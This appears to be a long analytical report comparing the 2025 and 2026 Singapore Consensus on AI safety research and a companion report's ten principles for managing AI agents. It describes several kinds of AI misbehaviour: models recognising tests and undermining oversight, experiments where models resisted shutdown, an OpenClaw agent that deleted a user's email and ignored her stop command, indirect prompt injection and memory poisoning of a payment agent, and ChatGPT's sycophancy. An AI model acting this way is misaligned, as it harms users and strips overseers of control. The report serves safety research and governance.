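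Switching a system off can also be complicated. If an AI system driving a car shuts down, something else has to take over the driving.

The Singapore Consensus treats AI that might actively resist control as a separate problem. Research on corrigibility, for example, looks for ways to ensure that a powerful agent lets an authorised person change its goals or shut it down. Another proposal, Bengio's "Scientist AI", is a system that would supervise an agent without being one itself. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action violates any plausible interpretation of the safety rules, and reject actions that might be unsafe.

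Ashby's law, from cybernetics, the study of control systems, may limit what oversight can achieve. It holds that a controller generally needs at least as much complexity as the thing it controls. Song and colleagues conclude that human speed, attention and expertise limit which AI systems people could control, even with AI assistance. Taken literally, the law also counts against another of their priorities, using less capable AI systems to oversee more capable ones. It may be less of an obstacle if the overseer only has to recognise a few dangerous kinds of action, rather than match everything the stronger system can do.

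*AI ecosystem monitoring* extends from single systems to the wider world of AI. Most of its topics involve tracking something:

| What to track | Possible method | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How people use AI | Usage data from AI providers | Protecting users' privacy |
| AI-generated content | Watermarks, origin labels and detection software | People can remove or alter the marks |
| Open-weight models | Marks in the weights or in the model's answers | The marks may not survive further training |
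| AI agents on the web | Ways for agents to prove their identity | Developers have to agree on a standard |
| Companies' risk management | Outside assessment of their safety frameworks | Companies disclose too little |

Several of these methods are fairly easy to defeat. Song and colleagues compare them to fingerprinting, which still helps investigators even though criminals can evade it.

The 2025 Consensus gives *societal resilience research* only one paragraph, but the second edition made it a separate area a year later. Song and colleagues warn that AI may cause a series of connected harms rather than one clearly defined event. They call for research on protecting economic, biological and information security and, more specifically, on how companies, governments and others should coordinate quickly to detect an AI incident, respond to it and recover.

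### Where the bioweapons filter belongs

Song and colleagues draw their three areas as overlapping circles. Developers can make a system behave as desired through its design (Area 2) or by controlling it afterwards (Area 3), and risk assessment (Area 1) measures whether it does. Assessment overlaps with the other two areas because some of its tools are useful for both design and control. Design and control overlap because people disagree about what counts as part of the system.

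The caption's example, as mentioned earlier, is a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. The area numbers it gives differ from those that follow from the authors' own definitions:

| What counts as the system | Role of the filter | Area in the caption | Area by the definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language model alone | Acts on the system from outside | 2, development | 3, control |
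| The model and the filter together | Is a component of the system | 1, risk assessment | 2, development |

Risk assessment would cover only measuring how well the filter works. Both numbers in the caption are one too low. They would be correct if development were Area 1 and control were Area 2, so the sentence may come from an earlier draft with different numbering.

The Singapore Consensus treats content filters as part of both development and control. Its glossary lists them among the components of an AI system, and by that definition they belong to development. Its chapter on control includes a company that checks its chatbot's answers with a classifier for unsafe text before users see them, and such a classifier is also a content filter.

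Each placement draws attention to different research questions. In the development chapter, the main difficulty is specifying which questions the filter should block, because some laboratory methods are useful for both harmless and harmful biology. In the control chapter, the concerns are false alarms and users who try to evade detection. A company that wants a good filter has to deal with all of these problems.

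### Areas of mutual interest

Song and colleagues use the term "areas of mutual interest" for safety research and information that developers would benefit from sharing widely, even with competitors. They compare this to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards, and manufacturers voluntarily share accident data. AI companies or countries could similarly report serious incidents to a shared system and learn from each other's failures.

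The Singapore Consensus marks three other examples in its list of topics: carefully defined risk thresholds, what companies learn about which risk management practices work, and a warning that a new AI system could help criminals around the world. Such a warning would give others time to prepare. However, the document cautions that methods for bringing out a system's most dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share.

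These examples all come from the chapters on assessment and control. None come from development, probably because a method that makes a model safer often also makes it a better product. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training. A company that shared this kind of improvement would help its competitors.

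Song and colleagues argue that sharing is in everyone's interest because no organisation or country benefits from AI incidents. This is a stronger reason to want fewer incidents than to disclose one's own, because a company that reports an accident may suffer bad publicity while its competitors learn from it. Tegmark told Davies that companies can share their safety concerns without sharing their "secret sauce", which would protect their trade secrets but not their reputations.

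### Which research could rivals safely share?

Bucknall and colleagues examined this question for countries, and the Consensus bases its account of mutual interest on their paper. Five of the paper's authors, including Bengio, also contributed to the Consensus, so the two documents are not independent.

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both countries wanted to avoid accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about American weapons.

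Scientists cooperate on AI more than governments do. In 2017, China overtook the United Kingdom as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, though most of their work has no foreign co-authors. The American and Chinese governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their leaders agreed to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons under human control.

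Bucknall and colleagues considered four ways in which cooperation on safety research could backfire. It could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival in particular, expose other sensitive information, or give a hostile partner an opportunity to cause harm. They rated four areas of research against these risks:

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Creates an opening for harm |
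|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

The ratings are the authors' judgements, supported by arguments and examples rather than measurements. They looked only at the risks of each kind of cooperation and left the benefits to future work, so a government can't tell from the table which kind is most worthwhile.

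Protocols did best because developing one, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly means writing down what all the parties already know. The main danger is that countries and companies sometimes steer international standards towards their own interests.

Verification mechanisms are ways to check claims about AI, such as how much computing power a data centre contains. Checking a claim usually doesn't make anyone's AI more capable. But an inspector who visits the data centre might learn about its security systems, and a country that helps develop verification tools could hide a flaw in them that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

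Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. Computers that a joint project buys for safety experiments could also be used to train a harmful system.

Evaluations carry a different risk, because the techniques testers use to get the best possible performance out of a model can be useful to anyone. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built this instruction into some of their products. Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks or help build weapons can also require specialist knowledge that governments keep secret.

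Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification mechanisms and protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation between rivals. They also point to less sensitive work in the other two areas, such as testing whether models produce false or biased content, and they don't advise against cooperation in either area.

Song and colleagues cite this paper when they name "risk evaluations" as an area for cooperation, although the paper rates evaluations as one of the harder areas. The two positions are compatible if countries share their findings but keep their most sensitive methods private. For example, a government can warn others that a model is dangerous without explaining how its testers exposed the danger.

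The two documents also use the word "verification" differently. In the Consensus it means showing that an AI system meets its specification, which it treats as part of development. Bucknall and colleagues also use the word for checking whether countries are keeping an international agreement. The Consensus covers that kind of checking mainly in its chapter on control, under mechanisms built into computer chips that can show who is running what, and where.

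## The 2026 Singapore Consensus: what was added, moved and dropped

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) also organised the second Singapore meeting, which took place on 18 and 19 May 2026 with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. The updated Consensus came out in July. In *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, IMDA gave three reasons for revising the Consensus after only a year: new training methods had made AI much more capable, companies were likely to deploy many more AI agents soon, and misuse and incidents were increasing, including AI-generated sexual content, scams and cyberattacks.

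All eight members of the 2025 planning committee joined the new steering committee, along with six others, including Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab. The 2026 contributors include employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, whereas the 2025 list had nobody from a Chinese company that builds large models. Neither list includes anyone from a US federal agency.

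Teo had expected systems of several interacting agents to come up at the meeting (*Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*), and the 2026 edition has a new subsection on them. In May 2026, she mentioned offers of funding for the projects the Consensus prioritises, but didn't say who made the offers or how much they were worth (*Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*).

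### Three critical priorities

The first edition did not rank its topics. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) doesn't rank individual topics either, but it calls three groups of them critical because of what happened in the year between the two editions.

- *Misuse.* New models increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. On some benchmarks, models outperform PhD-level experts at biological and chemical tasks that could help with weapons, and users can consistently get around the safeguards.
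- *Open-weight models.* These are an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the task.
- *AI that undermines oversight.* Some models recognise tests, and developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, so their own staff may struggle to understand how the supervision works.

Misuse, open-weight models and AI that undermines oversight each span more than one area of the Singapore Consensus. It refers readers to the chapters on development, control and resilience for misuse, to development and resilience for open-weight models, and to assessment, control and resilience for AI that undermines oversight.

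The three groups are also broad. They cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, sexual imagery, open weights, testing and oversight, which together make up a large part of the document. A funder with a limited budget would still have to choose among them.

### Why resilience became a fourth area

Societal resilience had a single paragraph in 2025. It became a separate area in 2026 because, according to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, the growing number of incidents shows that preventing harm is not enough. They cite a rise of more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025 in photorealistic AI videos that appear to show child sexual abuse, although a rise that steep probably started from a small number. They also report that in 11 countries, 1.2 million children said someone had turned images of them into sexual deepfakes in the past year.

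But the same writers think existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. If so, those incidents show that companies neglected prevention, not that prevention has reached its limits. Stricter rules for companies might then help more than research on resilience. The argument for resilience is stronger for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can switch off its filters.

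The Consensus links its fourth area to the section on resilience that the *International AI Safety Report* had added five months earlier. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI that escapes human control. It argues that AI safety discussions have focused almost entirely on prevention and alignment, and that resilience looks more tractable because it requires neither a slowdown in AI development, which is politically contentious, nor a solution to alignment, which may not arrive in time.

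They also warn that stopping a dangerous AI system could itself cause harm, a problem the Consensus doesn't address. If a government had to shut down data centres to contain the system, hospitals and banks that depend on those data centres would need some way to keep working.

People use "resilience" loosely. Teo urged countries like Singapore to "build resilience, not fear", but her main examples were a testing initiative and a scheme to accredit independent testers. Both would fall under risk assessment in the Consensus.

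### What the fourth area contains

The chapter has three subsections. *AI ecosystem monitoring* covers six topics, four of which come from the 2025 subsection of almost the same name: how people use AI, where content comes from, where models come from, and who has computing hardware. The fifth, user monitoring, was elsewhere in the 2025 control chapter, where it meant looking for malicious users. It now also includes looking for vulnerable users whom a chatbot might harm. The sixth, awareness of how developers use AI internally, is new.

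The advice on tracing AI-generated content also changed. The 2025 Singapore Consensus called for more reliable methods and for their integration into products. The 2026 Singapore Consensus described standardisation and integration as the largest barrier, which is more a problem of getting companies to act than of research.

Researchers who analysed posts on a ChatGPT forum found a sharp rise in discussions of emotional dependence nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on it. Their study is one of the best examples of what ecosystem monitoring can achieve, and its method is much the same as tracking usage, but the 2026 edition puts it in the risk assessment chapter because it concerns the effects of AI on society.

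*Incident response and resilience* is closest to the usual meaning of resilience. It has five goals:

- preparing for biological, chemical, cyber and deepfake threats
- giving defenders an advantage over attackers, often with AI built for defence
- developing ways to report and respond to incidents
- teaching people to recognise AI propaganda and scams
- helping institutions recover from disruption

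People get better at handling incidents through practice, but nobody wants more large incidents to practise on. The 2026 Singapore Consensus therefore proposes learning from smaller ones. It describes the cyberattacks it expects to follow Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, as crucial preparation for worse attacks later.

At an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland in October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for sharing AI incident reports, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

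*Infrastructure and institutions for AI agents* starts with ways for agents to identify themselves to websites and each other. Developers increasingly give agents identity credentials, but some popular agents ignore the files that specify what automated visitors to a website may access. Tools for detecting harmful behaviour mostly work inside a single company's system, so they can miss harmful interactions between agents from different companies.

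The institutions in this subsection are rules and organisations that would give agents a reason to behave well. For example, an agent's reputation could follow it from one transaction to the next, or a mediator could settle disputes between agents. This kind of research is hard to distinguish from AI policy research, which the Consensus excludes.

### Topics that changed place

Several topics are in both editions, often in nearly the same words, but under different headings:

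| Topic | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model's written reasoning is faithful | Development, under interpretability (2.3.3) | Control, under monitoring (3.1) |
| Tracing a model's behaviour to its training data | Development, under interpretability (2.3.3) | Development, under training data (2.2.1) |
| Safety by design | Development, under design (2.2.6) | Development, under verification (2.3.2) |
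| User monitoring | Control, under conventional monitoring (3.1.1) | Resilience, under ecosystem monitoring (4.1) |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Control (3.2) | Resilience (4.1) |
| Agent authentication | Control, under ecosystem monitoring (3.2) | Resilience, under agent infrastructure (4.3) |
| Incident response | Control, under conventional intervention (3.1.2) | Resilience (4.2) |

Five of these topics moved from one area to another. Control lost the most topics, going from 20 with their own headings in 2025 to five in 2026. The 2025 count includes hardware mechanisms twice because they appeared under both monitoring and intervention. Seven of the original 20 moved to the fourth area, and eight no longer have an entry.

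A model's chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering, and it is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. The 2025 edition treats faithful reasoning as a way of understanding a model during verification, while the 2026 edition treats it as a condition for monitoring the model in use. The research problem is the same, and both editions use the example of a model that gives a logical argument for an answer it chose because the correct option was always "B". Researchers would probably do the same experiments for either purpose.

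The 2026 edition moved safety by design from design to verification, and moved training-data attribution the other way. Safety by design means building a system so that engineers can prove it meets its specification, or at least estimate the probability that it does. Either heading makes sense, because an engineer who assembles a program from verified components is building and verifying at the same time. The overview of the 2026 development chapter still lists these methods under design. Data attribution finds the training examples behind a particular behaviour. This helps to explain the behaviour, which was its purpose in 2025, and to choose better training data, which is its purpose now.

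User monitoring is the least convincing of the moves. A company that searches its user accounts for hackers is trying to prevent people from doing harm with its product, and this work is no more "societal" than it was a year earlier. In late 2025, Anthropic reported detecting and blocking people using its Claude models to automate cyberattacks. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues use this case as an example of both user monitoring and incident response.

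Most of the topics that moved produce information about AI systems, which people can use at several stages. Methods that change the model directly mostly stayed in place. Filtering pretraining data, for instance, has to happen before pretraining. The stage is therefore fairly fixed for interventions on the model, while research that measures, traces or monitors can fit more than one stage. A funder who compared spending on "control" in 2025 and 2026 could find a sharp fall even if every project had continued unchanged.

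The 2025 edition showed the overlap between its areas more clearly, by drawing them as intersecting circles. The 2026 edition omits that diagram and its caption about the bioweapons filter. It presents development as work before deployment and control as work after it, which makes the boundary look firmer than the moves suggest.

### Topics that lost their entry

Some 2025 topics have no entry in the 2026 main report, although parts of them survive elsewhere:

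| Topic in 2025 | Closest match in the 2026 main report |
|---|---|
| Metrology | Discussion of whether benchmarks reflect real-world behaviour |
| Searching specifications for loopholes | A mention in the overview of the development chapter |
| Resistance to harmful distillation | None |
| Targeted model editing | A mention in the same overview |
| Explainability | None |
| Studying goals in AI systems | New research on the psychology of models |
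| Model organisms | None |
| Modular systems that are easy to monitor | None |
| Off-switches and override protocols | Real-time monitoring and intervention in general |
| Corrigibility and agent foundations | Tests of whether systems resist shutdown |
| Containment | Sandboxing, which limits what an agent can affect |
| Human-centric oversight | A remark that human involvement is essential |
| Logging infrastructure | Event-loggers, as one kind of monitor |
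| Assessing companies' risk management frameworks | Discussion of safety within organisations |

Off-switches, logging and human oversight also appear in the companion report's principles for agents. The 2026 Singapore Consensus doesn't explain the other omissions, so it is unclear whether these topics were judged less important, cut to shorten the list or lost in the reorganisation.

The most surprising omission from the 2026 edition is corrigibility, the research on agents that accept correction and shutdown. The edition describes more evidence of the problem than the first did, including experiments in which models resisted shutdown. It covers how to measure whether a system resists shutdown, but no longer has an entry on how to design one that doesn't.

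Dropping model organisms (AI systems with planted faults) is also strange, because in 2025 Tegmark and colleagues called this work important and cited a survey that found it underrepresented.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus dropped defences against distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. Attackers can use distillation to copy a closed model's abilities. The omission is harder to explain because IMDA named distillation as one of the training methods behind recent improvements in AI.

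The 2026 Singapore Consensus changed some judgements on topics that it left in place. The 2025 edition described the evidence on filtering training data as mixed. The 2026 edition is more positive, partly because one study found that filtering out text about biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning that knowledge than safeguards added after pretraining did. It also lists shared filters as an area of mutual interest, since no developer benefits from having weapons instructions or child abuse material in its data. The 2025 chapter on development listed no areas of mutual interest.

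Mechanistic interpretability tries to understand a model from its internal workings. The first edition of the Singapore Consensus described it as a unique way to assess what happens inside a model, but the 2026 edition questions how much practical value it adds over simpler methods. The 2026 edition also warns that techniques for supervising very capable AI could encourage companies to build systems that people can't reliably monitor.

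### Research priorities by policy area

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds an index, "Research Priorities by Policy Area", which regroups the topics under seven headings. Most of the headings name a kind of harm or a group of people to protect. The index begins by repeating that the Consensus is not a policy document, although in the official version the page header for this index reads "Implications for policymakers".

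The index lets an official responsible for child safety find the relevant work without reading all the research on development or control. The entries under that heading come from three different areas and include filters for training data, ways to remove a model's ability to create fake nude images, tools for detecting AI-generated pictures, and studies of how often children suffer this abuse. The heading also includes a short statement of what is holding back progress, which in this case is mainly the difficulty of getting existing methods adopted.

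At the most detailed numbered level, the main report has 21 subsections. The table counts how many of them the writers cite under each heading, leaving out repeat citations:

| Heading | Assessment | Development | Control | Resilience | Total | Areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Biological and chemical security | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Child safety and image-based abuse | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
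| Mental health and consumer protection | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| AI agents in the economy | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Open-weight models | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Loss of control and automated AI development | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

Each of the seven headings draws on at least two of the four areas, and only the AI agents heading draws on all four. All seven draw on resilience, but only the headings for AI agents and loss of control draw on the control area.

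That contrast depends on where the 2026 Consensus drew the boundary between control and the new fourth area, so it is weaker support for the fourth area than it looks. In 2025, ecosystem monitoring and resilience were both part of control. If they still were, all seven headings would draw on control. Three headings (child safety, AI agents and loss of control) cite the fourth area only for ecosystem monitoring, not for absorbing harm or recovering from it.

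The zeros can also mislead. Biological security has no reference to control, yet the control chapter covers filters on chatbot answers, an obvious way to stop a chatbot from helping someone make a weapon. Open-weight models have no reference to assessment because the relevant tests, in which evaluators deliberately retrain a model to cause harm, are in the development chapter.

A note at the end of the index lists research relevant to every heading, such as agreed risk thresholds, shared incident reporting, and chips that can prove what is running on them. Including these would give every heading at least one reference to assessment, control and resilience, but would add no references to development.

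The index omits five subsections. One is the new subsection on agent infrastructure, apparently left out by mistake. The index lists ways to identify agents under the number for ecosystem monitoring, where agent authentication would have gone in the old arrangement. The other four, all in the development section, cover honesty, interaction between several agents, quantitative verification, and understanding a model's behaviour and internal workings.

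### Loss of control without development

The loss-of-control heading is the only one with no reference to development. Its priorities include tests that work even when a model detects that it is being tested, clear red lines, checks on AI supervisors, readable chains of thought, and AI guardrails that don't act on their own. These are all ways to measure or supervise an existing system, and none is about designing a system that is less likely to escape control.

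This could be deliberate. The Singapore Consensus introduces the index as a selection of the most urgent research, and this heading also covers companies that use AI to automate their own safety work, for which supervision is the immediate concern. The same pattern appears in the executive summary and the opening of the control chapter, which call for new methods of "alignment" against AI that undermines oversight but refer readers to the chapters on assessment, control and resilience.

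The development chapter still suggests ways to limit a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence. It also covers training that accidentally teaches models to seek power or sabotage tasks, and lists loss of control among the risks of powerful agents. Its subsection on understanding models includes techniques for detecting deception.

The renumbering is more direct evidence. The priority on readable chains of thought refers to the control chapter, but in 2025 this topic belonged to development. The loss-of-control heading has no reference to development, but it would have had one if the topic had stayed there.

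Other references also suggest that the numbering was not fully checked after the reorganisation. One sentence refers to subsection 1.6, which no longer exists. Another places the areas of mutual interest in chapters 1 to 3, although the new fourth chapter names two of them.

The gap therefore probably comes more from how the writers built the index than from a decision that design doesn't matter for loss of control. They do seem to lean towards supervision, though, and dropping corrigibility reinforces that. A funder who relied on the index alone could spend a whole loss-of-control budget on tests and monitoring without learning that the document also recommends research on limiting a system's autonomy before deployment.

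## The 2026 companion report: ten principles for managing AI agents

The companion report is the second half of the 2026 Singapore Consensus file. In it, Bengio and colleagues set out ten principles for managing AI agents, which they define by their ability to perceive, plan, remember and act. They place each principle in one of three stages: design and development, testing and deployment, or operation and monitoring.

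### From research topics to working practice

Companies' adoption of agents has outpaced agreement on how to run them safely. Bengio and colleagues report that doubts about reliability and security had become a barrier to adoption. Most existing frameworks for managing AI risk barely cover agents. According to Fintech News Singapore, Teo said at an IBM event that such frameworks are mostly based on the assumption that people are still involved in decisions.

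Governments in Singapore, China and the United States had also begun drafting standards for agents, and a shared set of principles could help keep these compatible. If companies could have prevented many recent incidents with known methods, as the main report argues, then a list of what other companies already do might help them more than a list of open research questions.

To compile that list, the writers searched research papers, developers' documentation, laws and standards for practices that several organisations had adopted or recommended independently. They treat this agreement as a useful signal for practitioners but call their findings exploratory. The agreement is weaker than evidence that a practice works, because developers can copy each other or make the same mistake. Many of the examples are companies' descriptions of their own products, and employees of some of those companies,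 including Anthropic, Alibaba and Microsoft, contributed to the 2026 Consensus.

### Design and development

Suppose a furniture company wants an agent to read its email, match suppliers' invoices to its orders and pay them. A software firm develops the agent using another company's language model. The furniture company is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to use. It runs the agent on a cloud provider's computers.

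*Least privilege* means giving the agent only the access that the current task requires. The payment agent should not be able to send money while it is reading email, and permission to pay one invoice should not carry over to the next. The software firm builds these limits, the furniture company sets them, and the cloud provider isolates the agent from other systems. Anthropic's coding agent, for instance, has one barrier around its files and another around its network connection. It needs both because a hijacked agent could get around either barrier if the other were missing. Bengio and colleagues consider least privilege one of the clearest areas of agreement.

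*Traceable identity* means people can establish which agent acted, for whom and with what authority. The payment agent should have its own credentials instead of using the accounts manager's login, so the bank can tell the agent from the manager. Google Cloud ties an agent's credentials to the environment where it runs, so a thief can't use them elsewhere. The companion report describes this kind of identity management as maturing into shared cloud infrastructure. Short-lived agents are harder to handle, since a system may create and delete them too quickly for lasting credentials to be practical.

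*Auditability* means authorised people can reconstruct what the agent did. The software firm builds a log of every email the agent reads, every tool it uses and every payment it makes. The furniture company has to protect the log, which is a target because it contains bank details. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework proposes linking the entries cryptographically so that nobody can alter one unnoticed. Some of this technology is already in use, and regulators are converging on automatic, tamper-evident logs as a minimum.

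### Testing and deployment

The companion report finds fewer established practices at this stage than in design.

*Validated deployment* means matching tests and release conditions to the agent's autonomy, its abilities and the sensitivity of its work. Amazon Web Services recommends starting with mandatory human oversight and having the system reduce its own autonomy after a security alert. The furniture company could limit the agent to preparing payments for the first month, then let it pay invoices below $500 by itself. The software firm supplies the tests, and an independent evaluator checks the agent under realistic conditions. Governments increasingly treat release criteria as an obligation, but methods for testing several agents together are at an early stage.

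*Adversarial resilience* is the ability to withstand, detect and recover from attacks. An email to the furniture company could contain hidden text telling the agent that a supplier has changed its bank account. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The model's developer tests the model against attacks, the software firm tests the agent, and the furniture company tests the connections to its email and bank. Tencent has released an open-source tool that continuously scans agents and their connections for vulnerabilities. The companion report calls adversarial resilience an emerging priority. Defences that pass today's tests can still fail against new attacks.

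*Multi-agent stability* concerns failures that arise between agents, even when each works properly alone. For example, a supplier's billing agent might reissue an invoice whenever it receives a query, while the furniture company's payment agent sends a query whenever it receives a second invoice for the same order. The two could exchange messages indefinitely. Anthropic's service for running agents limits how many can work at once and how far they can delegate a task. But neither company controls both sides of the exchange, so limits inside one system may not be enough. This is among the newest of the ten principles, and the report lists multi-agent governance as a pressing open problem.

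### Operation and monitoring

*Runtime assurance* means checking that the agent still has the properties it had when it passed its tests. A fake email in March could plant a false account number in the payment agent's memory, and the agent might use it in April. Tencent Cloud runs each session on a separate virtual machine and clears its memory at the end. That would remove the false number, along with anything useful the agent had learned about suppliers. A less drastic option is to check information before it enters long-term memory and keep earlier versions of the memory that can be restored. Several cloud providers now offer continuous monitoring, although Bengio and colleagues describe the principle as still taking shape.

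*Interruptibility* means that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse the agent's actions, and that the agent can't interfere with this. IBM's framework has a "containment ladder" that begins by slowing the agent's use of tools, then cuts off sensitive resources, and shuts the agent down only in critical cases. There is broad agreement that people need a way to stop an agent, but methods subtler than a shutdown are still being developed. For payments, reversal is the hardest part, because stopping the agent doesn't bring the money back. The furniture company could hold each payment for a few hours before releasing it.

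*Legibility* means that people can both reconstruct the agent's decisions and understand them. A log could correctly list 300 steps without helping a clerk see why the agent paid one supplier twice. A tool from the Shanghai AI Lab traces an action to the planning step, choice of tool or misunderstanding that led to it. Legibility is one of the best-established requirements in AI governance, but the methods for achieving it are less developed. Conventional ways of explaining AI decisions work poorly for long sequences of actions, and an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision.

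*Human oversight* means that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky and reversible an action is. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required users to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Other major platforms have similar systems, but approving every action is already difficult. If the payment agent proposed 200 payments a day and a clerk spent a minute on each, approval would take more than three hours, and the clerk would probably stop reading carefully. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause such fatigue deliberately. Anthropic found that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often, which suggests that they still supervise them, but in a different way.

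### Who is responsible

All ten principles assign tasks to both the agent's developer and its deployer. Four also assign tasks to cloud providers, two to the developers of the underlying models, and one to independent evaluators. The model developer has no tasks under operation and monitoring, although a change to the model could alter how the payment agent behaves. The nearest safeguard is under traceable identity, which requires the model developer to signal significant changes.

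None of the ten lists of tasks mentions the open-source ecosystem, although the companion report's conclusion includes it among those with primary responsibility for some controls. If the furniture company downloaded a free agent, the project's programmers would presumably take on the developer's tasks. But they would have no control over where the agent ran, and the companion report says that in such cases part of the responsibility shifts to the deployer.

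Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta and contributed to the 2026 Consensus, was in that position in February 2026. She had connected OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, to her inbox and told it to confirm before acting. Ahmed (2026) recounts in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that the agent had worked on a small "toy" inbox, but her real one was much larger. According to Yue's account in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, when it shortened its record of earlier text to save space. It started deleting her email and kept going when she told it from her phone to stop. She had to run to the computer hosting it to shut it down.

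Several principles apply to this case. The test was too unlike real use (validated deployment), the agent's state changed while it was running (runtime assurance), and the stop command didn't work (interruptibility). The rule requiring Yue's approval for deletions was also only text in the agent's memory. Software outside the agent that blocked unapproved deletions would have kept working after that text was lost. Singapore's guidance on OpenClaw similarly recommends putting off-switches on a separate system that the agent can't tamper with.

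The AI Incident Database lists Yue as both the deployer and one of the people harmed. The companion report makes whoever controls an agent's environment responsible for undoing the agent's effects. In this case that was Yue, who owned the computer. Duties like this suit a company with a security team better than a person using an agent at home.

Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, discussed the case at a technology conference in Barcelona. Ahmed reports that she criticised companies for blaming their algorithms when something goes wrong, and called for audits that trace a failure from end to end. Auditability and traceable identity would provide the evidence for such an audit, but they wouldn't settle who should pay for the damage. The companion report leaves liability and insurance to future work.

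### Two lifecycles in one volume

The main report treats risk assessment as a separate area, while the companion report puts testing between design and operation. The table matches each principle to its closest equivalents in the 2026 main report and in the 2025 edition by SCAI:

| Principle | Stage in the companion report | Area in the 2026 main report | Research topic in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
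| Least privilege | Design | Development | Containment |
| Traceable identity | Design | Societal resilience | Agent authentication |
| Auditability | Design | Control | Logging infrastructure |
| Validated deployment | Testing | Risk assessment | Assessing dangerous capabilities |
| Adversarial resilience | Testing | Development | Adversarial robustness testing |
| Multi-agent stability | Testing | Development | Robustness with several agents |
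| Runtime assurance | Operation | Control | System state monitoring |
| Interruptibility | Operation | Control | Off-switches |
| Legibility | Operation | Control | Readable chains of thought |
| Human oversight | Operation | Control | Override protocols |

The two lifecycles match at the operation stage, where all four principles correspond to control. They differ most at the design stage, where the three principles fall into three different areas of the main report. Traceable identity is one of the first things the software firm must build, but the main report covers it in its last area because websites and other companies also have to recognise an agent's credentials.

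The companion report's order suits the furniture company and the software firm, which need to know what must be ready before the agent can make its first payment. It also suits officials who write standards for such companies, since many standards already follow the same order. The main report's arrangement is better for funders, researchers and independent testers, because measuring what AI systems can do is a separate specialty.

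Either choice can mislead readers used to the other. A company might think "testing" ends before launch, although Bengio and colleagues say that validated deployment requires reassessment for as long as the agent operates. But when assessment is a separate area, a company can't easily see which results it needs before each decision.

Neither lifecycle has a stage for retirement. The companion report acknowledges this and lists what such a stage would involve, including revoking credentials, stopping background tasks and preserving audit records. If the furniture company stopped using its payment agent but left the agent's credentials active, someone who found them might still be able to send money.

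### Research topics that became practices

The companion report turns several research topics from 2025 into instructions. In 2025, the main difficulty with override protocols was balancing safety against efficiency, and SCAI proposed developing a numerical measure of how much control people have over a system. The companion report has no such measure and instead cites Singapore's rule that people should approve actions that are high-stakes, irreversible, unusual or on a list the user has chosen. A company can apply that rule now, but it still has to decide, for example, which payments count as high-stakes.

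The guidance on off-switches changed more. The 2025 edition treated them partly as an engineering problem and partly as a question of corrigibility, which means designing agents that accept being switched off. The companion report keeps the engineering approach and recommends that developers put the switch where the agent can't access it.

That is a sensible solution for a payment agent, and much easier to build than an agent with no reason to resist. But it works only if the agent can't get around the barrier, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable agent might evade a shutdown to preserve its goals. The companion report also excludes agents that work as engineered but pursue the wrong goals. Corrigibility research, which the main report dropped, was meant for these agents.

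## The April 2025 ChatGPT sycophancy update: one failure across all stages

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because the chatbot flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to please users at the expense of truth or their welfare. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes such a model as exploiting quirks in the people who judge its answers, so that the answers seem better without any real improvement.

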